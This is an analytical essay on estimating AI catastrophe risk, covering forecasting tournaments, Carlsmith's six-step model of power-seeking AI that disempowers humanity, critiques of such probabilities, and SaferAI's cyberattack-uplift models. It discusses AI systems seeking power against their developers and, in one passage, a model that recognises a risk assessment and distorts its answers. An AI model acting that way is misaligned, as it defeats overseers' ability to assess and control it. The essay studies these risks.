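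For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would have ignored those researchers completely. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible, but it also means that much of the disagreement was about whose reasoning to trust, which testing AI systems will not settle.

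### Agreement over a thousand years

After a participant suggested also asking about longer periods and milder disasters, the researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The table gives the median estimate of the chance that at least one would happen.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
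|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' periods add up to more than their total because medians don't have to add up.)

The groups' initial estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 differed by a factor of 250, but their estimates for a wider set of disasters over a thousand years were close, at 30% and 40%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that AI might take a long time to master the last few per cent of tasks, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide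 not to deploy powerful systems widely.

The groups agreed partly because of how the question was worded. A fall in well-being is much easier to imagine than extinction, and the sceptics gave a higher estimate than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause such a fall by 2100. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were still 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. But the labels "sceptic" and "concerned" can mislead, because several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

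### How much needed numbers

The conditional forecasts behind the cruxes look fragile. One question was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if it did was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, well above their usual figure, and 17% when they spent an hour, well below it. The estimate may have fallen because some of them decided that such events would force governments to act. Individual answers in the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%.

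People also seem to be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that specific policies would make little difference to them, but several lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying more attention. With only 22 participants, most of the cruxes were too close together to rank reliably, so the 5.35% is best read as a rough indication that the amount is small.

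Interviews could have revealed much of what the project learned. Both the contrast between default-success and default-failure and the sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments came from what people wrote and said. *Why They Disagree* takes a similar approach with conversations on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorting the differences between people who fear AI and people who welcome it into disputes about definitions, facts, causes and morals. An interviewer could also have asked people whether explosive growth would make them more or less worried, and would have found the same split without asking for probabilities.

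FRI's participants had to write down an overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe and another that assumed mandatory testing. The median participant in each group gave the same estimate for both, a finding that doesn't depend on either estimate being right. It would have been harder to learn from interviews that the dispute over government testing didn't matter, because most people would probably say it was relevant if asked.

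Finding the thousand-year result also required numbers. Sherman Kent's colleagues had used the same words for very different odds, while FRI's participants risked using different words for similar odds. A sceptic who says that AI might go badly in the end and a worried researcher who says that it probably will sound as though they disagree, even if one means 30% and the other 40%.

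## Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe and the dispute over using such numbers in policy

FRI's participants started from overall estimates of AI risk and looked for questions that might change them. Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, had already built an estimate from its parts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided one route to catastrophe into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. More than thirty other people then gave their own probabilities for the same steps, so readers can compare what they learn from the steps with what they learn from the total.

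### The six premises

Carlsmith starts from the idea that money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal. An AI system that could plan, and whose goals differed from what its developers intended, might therefore try to gain power and stop people from taking it back. Unlike a melted reactor, it would then be working against the people trying to fix the problem.

Carlsmith considered what he called APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could do with power over people.

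| Step (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
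| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 40% for step 5, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith thought things would look dire by then, but that people might still get organised in time.

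Carlsmith put little trust in his overall estimate. His lowest and highest figures for the steps produced results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave numbers anyway because he thought they would lead to more productive disagreement than a phrase such as "significant risk".

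Readers can also revise one step and keep the rest. The 65% for step 1 now looks low, because AI has advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. Raising it to 100% brings the total to 7.9%. That is probably too small an increase, since Carlsmith's 40% for step 3 took into account that researchers might have 50 years to work on the problem. If APS systems arrive early, the estimate for step 3 should go up as well.

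### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for a probability at each step, and twelve of them agreed to make their reviews public. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment, whose superforecasters reviewed the steps and answered other questions about AI.

The table compares Carlsmith's answers with those of the superforecasters and four of the reviewers. Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers, and the fourth is an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

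| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

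Kokotajlo's overall estimate is about three million times Thorstad's, but they almost agree on when APS systems will be possible and on whether losing power to them would be a catastrophe. Most of the gap comes from steps 3 and 5, where their answers differ by factors of 750 and 190, so a debate between them about the pace of AI progress would do little to narrow it.

Like the two hypothetical assessors who both put the risk to a city's water supply at 2%, Wallace and the engineer reached similar totals for different reasons. Wallace's estimate is low because he doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070. The engineer thought that was very likely but expected early warnings to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. If such systems arrive, Wallace's other answers imply a 17% chance that humanity loses power, while the engineer's imply a 2.5% chance of catastrophe. So although they seemed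 to agree in 2021, they should disagree strongly as AI improves, and nobody could have known that from their totals.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that the first three steps all occur, twice Carlsmith's figure. If those steps do occur, the superforecasters' remaining medians imply only a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with his 25%. The dispute is mainly about whether people could limit the damage once dangerous systems were in use.

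Step 6 of Carlsmith's estimate is a judgment about whether a future in which AI systems had taken power from humans would be much worse than the alternatives. This is largely a question of values rather than prediction, so two people could expect exactly the same events and still report different risks.

A careful reader could have learned a good deal from the reviewers' written objections alone. Wallace's doubts about timing, for instance, are clear without the numbers. But most reviewers listed several objections, and only the numbers show which one lowers a reviewer's total estimate the most.

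### Whether many steps make a risk look small

The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. A group's medians don't have to multiply to its overall median, so this gap could mean little. But Kokotajlo's own six answers show a gap too, multiplying to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%.

Some critics would expect gaps like these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost anything look improbable by dividing it into steps. His favourite example, which titotal also discusses in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

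*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that Silver probably failed to imagine how much he would have learned by the later stages. A candidate who has won primaries until March is probably stronger than he looked the previous summer. The same could be true of AI. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of four safeguards fails 90% of the time if it is hard and 10% if it is easy.

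| | First safeguard fails | Second | Third | Fourth | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring earlier failures | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Learning from earlier failures | 50% | 82% | 89% | 90% | 33% |

The first failure is strong evidence that control is hard, so the second becomes much more likely. An analyst who keeps assigning 50% underestimates the risk by a factor of five.

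People may also avoid very high probabilities because they sound overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives Yudkowsky's warning that anyone who does this can push the probability of anything towards zero by adding steps. If they never give a step more than 90%, the combined probability of ten steps can't exceed 35%, even if each step is practically certain.

The last problem is that a catastrophe might happen in a way that Carlsmith's premises don't cover. For instance, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, without having decided that it looked worth using. Carlsmith accepted this and called his result a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. He thought scenarios outside his premises might add a percentage point or two.

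Carlsmith had good replies to the general objection. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and some events need many things to happen first, which a short argument can hide. He also tried a version with three steps, assigned them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This was a weak check because, as he more or less admitted, he already knew the answer from the longer version.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the same three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He suspected that even this was too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But three steps are too few for their number to explain much of the gap between 5% and 77%, which comes mainly from Soares thinking each step far more likely than Carlsmith did.

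Silver's forecast is also weaker evidence than it looks, because critics picked it for having failed, and things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. As titotal points out, anyone using Silver's reasoning would have correctly dismissed earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain.

An obvious safeguard is to estimate the total directly as well and look into any difference, but direct estimates have their own bias. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years, because a lower figure would seem arrogant. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Reluctance to sound too sure can therefore lower an estimate made in steps and raise one made in a single guess. When the two differ, the true probability may lie between them, but the difference alone can't show where.

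The objection also applies to lists of what must go right to avoid catastrophe, like those of FRI's worried participants, which can overstate the risk. So the fallacy is a good reason to check Carlsmith's conditional probabilities, but not to assume that the real risk is higher than his total.

### How the choice of average changes the answer

Once people have estimated every step, someone has to combine their answers. In 2022 a health economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk, using steps adapted from Carlsmith's and assuming that human-level AI would be built. He then had a computer pick one answer for each step, possibly from different people, and multiply them. After 5,000 rounds he reported an overall risk of 1.6%.

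That figure depended on two choices. The first was how to average the probabilities. He used the geometric mean of odds, which means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root for n probabilities, and converting the result back to a probability. If two experts say 1% and 50%, the ordinary mean is 25.5%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean of those is about 1 to 10, or 9%.

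Which average is better depends on why the experts disagree. If they have seen the same evidence and each has misjudged it somewhat, the geometric mean often does better in practice. Suppose instead that a bag holds two coins, one of which lands heads 1% of the time and the other 50%. Someone who draws a coin at random and tosses it will get heads 25.5% of the time, and would lose money by offering bets on heads at 9%, the probability implied by the geometric mean of the odds. To choose an average for AI risk, an analyst has to decide whether the experts' estimates are more like noisy readings of one coin or descriptions of two different coins.

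The second choice was to mix answers from different people. This assumes that someone who is optimistic about one step is no more likely to be optimistic about the next. If one person gives each of the six steps a 20% probability and another gives each 90%, their overall probabilities average 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 3%.

Both choices had a large effect on the survey's result:

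| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The same 42 people's answers therefore support anything from 1.6% to 17.3%. Money was also at stake, because the economist was entering a contest run by a charitable fund. The fund put the risk at about 15% and said that an argument for a figure below 3% would greatly change its views. The choice of average alone determined whether his result fell above or below 3%.

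He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, because about half of his 5,000 results were that low. This goes too far, because the results show how much people disagree, and the share of low results is not the probability that we live in a low-risk world. His more useful finding was that self-described experts gave about a three in four chance that humanity would fail to contain a misbehaving AI, while everyone else thought the odds were roughly even. That disagreement accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two groups' overall risk estimates, whichever average is used.

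### The case against using the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that no one could give such reasons for any of the probabilities of AI catastrophe in circulation. This objection was more basic than a dispute over arithmetic. They didn't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts. They considered three ways of justifying a probability.

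One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers count as similar. There are no similar cases for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but these provide little evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

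Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a reliable theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones should be. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, and no theory predicts either nearly as well.

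That leaves subjective judgment, which they called "feelings dressed up as numbers". They pointed to FRI's tournament, in which a fairly worried AI expert's estimate was at least 100 times a fairly relaxed superforecaster's. They also read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that nobody can detect forecasters who exaggerate rare risks from their track records. They imagined one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that she never goes below 1%. They calculated that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting a better Brier score than the second.

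This claim is too strong. Their calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 80,000 would be enough to detect that difference, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Researchers could plausibly collect 800 such questions. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised, is that skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

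They also thought the estimates were probably too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that the people asking for restrictions should have to prove their case.

They recommended that governments avoid restricting AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They still saw a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record.

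### The probabilities behind a decision

The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Carlsmith wrote that people's actions often express bets about the future even when they make no forecast. Suppose a safety rule would cost a country $1 billion a year and cut the chance of a $1 trillion AI accident by a tenth. The rule pays for itself if the chance without the rule is above 1% a year. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower than that.

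Narayanan and Kapoor made such judgments too. They wrote that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk, which is a claim about probability without a number. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be so confident about this if the risk is so hard to estimate.

A stated number is also easier to challenge. A sceptic might put the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million, but also give a 1% chance of an AI cyberattack that would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. Those answers contradict each other, because the last two alone imply a risk of at least one in 100,000. If she had said "practically impossible", "unlikely" and "still very unlikely", the contradiction would have been hard to spot.

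This reply is a strong answer to the idea that governments can avoid probabilities altogether. It is weaker against the demand for justification, because a set of numbers can be consistent and still be unjustified. The $1 billion example suggests a compromise. The government only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 1%, and it can explain that judgment to the public. If serious estimates fall on both sides of 1%, as they often do for AI, the government should admit that the probabilities haven't settled the matter.

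Another comment on the essay raised a problem for both sides, which is that a risk estimate may be low because it assumes people will respond to the risk. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the chance of a catastrophic impact near zero, but that would be a bad reason to cancel the deflection programme. Carlsmith's 5% also assumes that governments and companies will probably respond to early failures. An official who cites the 5% as a reason to do nothing removes part of what kept it low. If he read the six steps behind the estimate, he could at least see that steps 4 and 5 depend on what officials like him do.

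### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a different way out. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance, and that ignorance matters far more for AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.)

Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Nobody has seen the other three. Since one of the three visible sides has a star, 1/3 is a reasonable probability that the next roll will be a star. But only one side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports that outcome only to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Up to four sides could have a star, which gives a plausibility of 4/6. Once someone has seen every side, all three figures are the same.

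For AI, Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first part, and plausibility is the sum of the first and third. He calculates the probability by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two. The table shows the results for the die, for two of his examples of an expert who says 25%, and for a small variation on the second example.

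| | Certain it will | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Expert who knows very little | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.997 |
| The same, with slightly less evidence against | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 50% | 0.999 |

The two experts who say 25% mean different things. One has the evidence and thinks the outcome is like a weighted coin toss, while the other has hardly any evidence and can't rule out a catastrophe. A policymaker would want to know which expert she was listening to, perhaps because more research could help the second but not the first.

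The last row shows that changing one entry from 0.003 to 0.001 doubles the probability, yet no expert can measure her own certainty to the third decimal place. So for people who know little, Lohn's method replaces one falsely precise number with three. He admits that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable" and says his main aim is clearer communication, not accuracy.

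As with the choice of average, the method an analyst uses to combine experts' judgments can affect the result more than anything the experts said. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they leave the rest of their confidence unassigned because they don't know, their combined belief is 32% and plausibility is 100%. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule puts both figures at 4.2%, and another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

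Plausibility could also alarm people for the wrong reason. Almost any danger that nobody has studied would have a plausibility close to 1, so a government couldn't use the figure to decide which dangers to study first. Lohn suggests that high plausibility figures might motivate stronger action on AI, but they would measure ignorance, and learning that a threat was real would not necessarily raise them.

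His practical advice is better than his arithmetic. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts could answer both questions in words, much as American intelligence analysts already state their confidence in the evidence separately from the probability.

### The premises and the headline figure

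Carlsmith's six steps have been useful even to people who don't accept his numbers. The reviewers used them to show where they disagreed, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its own claims to his premises. The steps were useful mostly because of their structure. Carlsmith wrote dozens of pages about them before he assigned any probabilities, and those pages would be just as good without the few that follow. The probabilities had narrower uses, such as showing that Wallace and the engineer agreed only by accident.

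Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much less useful when someone quotes it alone. It covers only catastrophes before 2070 in which AI systems seek power against their developers' wishes, so it leaves out harm done by people using AI. Someone who hears only "a 5% chance of AI catastrophe" learns neither these limits nor Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40%. The figure might still persuade a funder that the subject deserves a closer look, since that requires only that the risk isn't tiny, but it can't support a choice between policies.

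People also interpret such figures very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower. Repetition can also make a number seem better supported than it is. titotal describes how one prominent thinker's guess can become the moderate position in a community, as others adjust their estimates towards it and then take the agreement as confirmation.

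In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to "greater than 10%" but gave no new figures for the steps, so readers cannot tell which ones he changed. He could have doubled step 3 to 80%, which would make research on controlling AI systems' goals more urgent. Doubling step 5 would have had the same effect on the total, but it would be a reason to spend more on plans for containing AI systems after something has gone badly wrong.

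## SaferAI's models of AI-enabled cyberattack

Carlsmith was estimating a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, but criminals break into computers every day, so anyone estimating how much AI helps them has some data to start from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes numerical models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Its lead authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI risk management. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They cite WASH-1400 as a precedent and hope their work will likewise prove useful even if the first numbers are poor.

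### From a test score to a yearly loss

AI companies mostly measure what their systems can do, often with a standard set of tasks called a benchmark. A high score on a hacking benchmark is worrying, but it doesn't show how much damage criminals would cause. Touzet and colleagues likewise call capability scores inputs to a risk model, not its output. SaferAI tries to estimate the damage from the score in six steps.

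The modellers first choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The categories that Murray and colleagues suggest in their general methodology allow 560 combinations. SaferAI kept nine, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to elite state hackers stealing secrets. The modellers then divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss when it does. They split the chance of success into the stages of an attack, taken from a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, and include a stage only if failing at it would stop the attack.

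Third, they estimate every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, relying mostly on figures from before criminals widely used it. Fourth, they choose two benchmarks, with 40 tasks each, from more than twenty they considered. Cybench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had offered rewards for finding. Fifth, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. In the last step, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a range for the yearly loss.

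An invented scenario shows the multiplication with single figures in place of ranges.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Loss per successful attack | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$20 million** | **$54 million** |

None of the four factors even doubles, but the expected loss rises to 2.7 times its original level.

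### Nine experts and a language model

For the fifth step, which takes most of the effort, SaferAI uses a protocol called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first answer alone and write down their reasons. For each factor they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. They then discuss their answers to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and estimate again without having to agree.

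Experts can misunderstand even a narrow question. In an earlier pilot, Murray and colleagues asked about only one stage of an attack, creating malware, and told the experts that a criminal group without AI would succeed 25% of the time. The average estimate rose to 30–35% for a group using the AI systems of the time, and to 40–65% for one using a system that had mastered Cybench. Individual answers varied widely, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who they learned had misread the question.

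For the full study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They covered one scenario, in which a criminal group demands a ransom from a small company. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 estimates and then revised them. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. At that price, human estimates for all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000, far less than the $4 million spent on the Reactor Safety Study. Finding people who understand both AI and cybercrime and have weeks to spare is probably harder than finding the money.

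For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Murray and colleagues report that in the ransom scenario, where its answers could be compared with those of human experts, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the language model's figures for attackers, attempts and losses were each half the humans' figures, its total would be an eighth of theirs. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

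Nobody knows whether the human or the language model estimates are more accurate, and the human experts also made odd mistakes. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third as large. But the comparison suggests that eight of the nine risk models might look very different if people had supplied the numbers. For example, the finding that AI doesn't consistently help either the weakest or the strongest attackers depends almost entirely on a language model's estimates.

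Two of the results look especially doubtful. In the models of state espionage and of ransom demands against large companies, the expected loss fell when attackers gained access to the best AI of late 2025. The language model had reasoned that unreliable tools might get in skilled attackers' way, which is possible. Murray and colleagues also found a less interesting cause. The baseline ranges often had a long tail, and the language model tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution with this average:

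average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the loss from an attack without AI ranges from almost nothing to $20 million, with a most likely value of $1 million and an average of $4 million. Suppose the language model then estimates that the same attack with AI would cause a loss of $0.5 million to $3 million, most likely $1.5 million. The average is now about $1.6 million. The most likely loss has risen by half, but the average has fallen by 60%, so someone who saw only the totals might conclude that AI reduces the risk from spies.

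Jackson and colleagues have a more basic worry, that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI is circular. A more capable system might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and distort its answers. They want much better evidence that the practice works, but they don't want to rule it out, because human experts are so scarce.

### Discoveries and restatements

SaferAI presents several findings from the ransom scenario as early signs that the exercise is worthwhile. They all come from the human experts, so the language model's quirks don't affect them. But the output of a risk model that multiplies experts' estimates can easily look like a discovery when it only reflects the experts' opinions.

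The experts seemed to learn more from BountyBench than from Cybench, as their risk estimates rose more steeply when they imagined AI solving harder BountyBench tasks. This may be because BountyBench uses real software, which would be useful for benchmark designers to know. Murray and colleagues also suggest that the five BountyBench tasks they picked may simply cover a wider range of difficulty. The best AI of the time solved only 12.5% of BountyBench, compared with 55% of Cybench. The modellers had also assigned the two benchmarks to different factors, so the experts never judged the same factor using both. Until someone runs that comparison, the finding shows only how these nine experts responded to the two sets of tasks.

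The finding about attackers' obstacles sounds more useful. The experts thought attackers without AI would find it harder to gain greater control of a machine they had entered than to move to other machines, but that the reverse would be true for attackers using the AI of late 2025. They also expected initial entry to become a less important obstacle, relative to the others, once AI had mastered both benchmarks. A company could use this to decide which defences to strengthen first.

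But the ranking of obstacles is the experts' probabilities in reverse order. If they give one stage a 60% chance of success and another 65%, the first is the bigger obstacle, but if they think AI raises these chances to 75% and 68%, the second becomes the bigger one. The experts may still have learned something, because they judged the stages separately and nobody had asked them to rank the obstacles. With nine people and small gaps, though, the reversal could be due to chance. It is best treated as a hypothesis for investigators to check against real attacks, which will be difficult because failed attacks rarely become public.

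SaferAI's method of attributing the increase in risk to individual factors has the same limitation. It uses Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a total among its contributors. Murray and colleagues point out that in a model like theirs, each factor's share depends only on the logarithm of its own increase. In the invented scenario above, the chance of success is multiplied by 1.6 and the total by 2.7, so the chance of success has a share of log 1.6 / log 2.7, or 47%. The calculation is correct, but the table already shows that this factor grew the most.

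The third finding, that uncertainty widens as AI improves, is even closer to a restatement of what the experts put in. They gave wider ranges for systems that didn't exist yet, and the model's output became wider too. A related result goes beyond their answers. The researchers examined how much each of the four factors contributed to the uncertainty about the total, and no single factor explained most of it. If that is right, knowing the exact number of criminal groups would still leave the yearly loss very uncertain, which few experts could have worked out from their own answers.

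The best evidence that the process itself is useful comes from a small test of the reviewing. Murray and colleagues report in their methodology that they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer can't establish much, and spotting a planted error is easier than noticing that a plausible figure is wrong. Still, the Nimrod's fuel-leak estimate never got this kind of checking. A stronger test would give other reviewers the same claims in words instead of numbers and see whether they caught as many errors.

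### Five stages at 50%

Multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage of an attack can give a very inaccurate result if the stages are related. Suppose an attack has five stages and half of all attackers could get past each one. If the stages are independent, about 3% of attacks succeed (0.5⁵). If instead half of the attackers are skilled enough to pass all five stages and the rest would pass none, 50% of attacks succeed. That is sixteen times as many, although half of all attackers could still get past each stage. The table shows the chance of passing each stage for an attacker who has passed the earlier ones.

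| How the stages are related | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| Partly related | 50% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 21% |
| Succeed or fail together | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

SaferAI asks experts for the chance of success at each stage, given that the attacker succeeded at the one before. Experts therefore aren't forced into the first row, and one who believes in the last row can answer 100% for the later stages. But experts may forget the condition and judge each stage separately, which is the mistake Yudkowsky saw in Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump. The modellers couldn't detect this from the answers alone, because a row of 50s might also be what the expert really thinks.

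Assuming independence is a bigger problem when the simulation combines the four main factors. Suppose an expert thinks there will be either 100 or 300 successful attacks next year, with equal probability, and that each will cost either $1 million or $3 million, also with equal probability. If the number of attacks and the cost per attack are independent, the expected loss is $400 million and there is a 25% chance of the worst case, $900 million. But profitable attacks attract more criminals. If the higher cost always comes with the higher number of attacks, the expected loss is $500 million and the chance of the worst case is 50%. The simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time, so it keeps a pessimist's answers together, but it connects the factors within that expert's answers only through the AI system's benchmark scores.

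Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume the factors are independent and that this is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. But estimating the connections between factors takes a lot of work, because five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45. SaferAI's researchers accept the criticism but worry that experts would estimate the connections badly, which might do more harm than leaving them out.

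### Fabien Roger's objection

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that SaferAI should build its totals from narrow questions. He would show cybersecurity experts an AI system, tell them everything known about what it can do, and ask how much damage they expect in a year. He thinks this would probably be more accurate, because experts could allow for things SaferAI's model leaves out. For example, companies that lose too much money will improve their defences, and governments might step in. He still wants experts to explain their reasoning, with explicit models if they like, because that makes their forecasts easier to check.

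SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. Roger called this a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers. A modeller who multiplies the agreed answers replaces that disagreement with a formula that most of the experts might reject.

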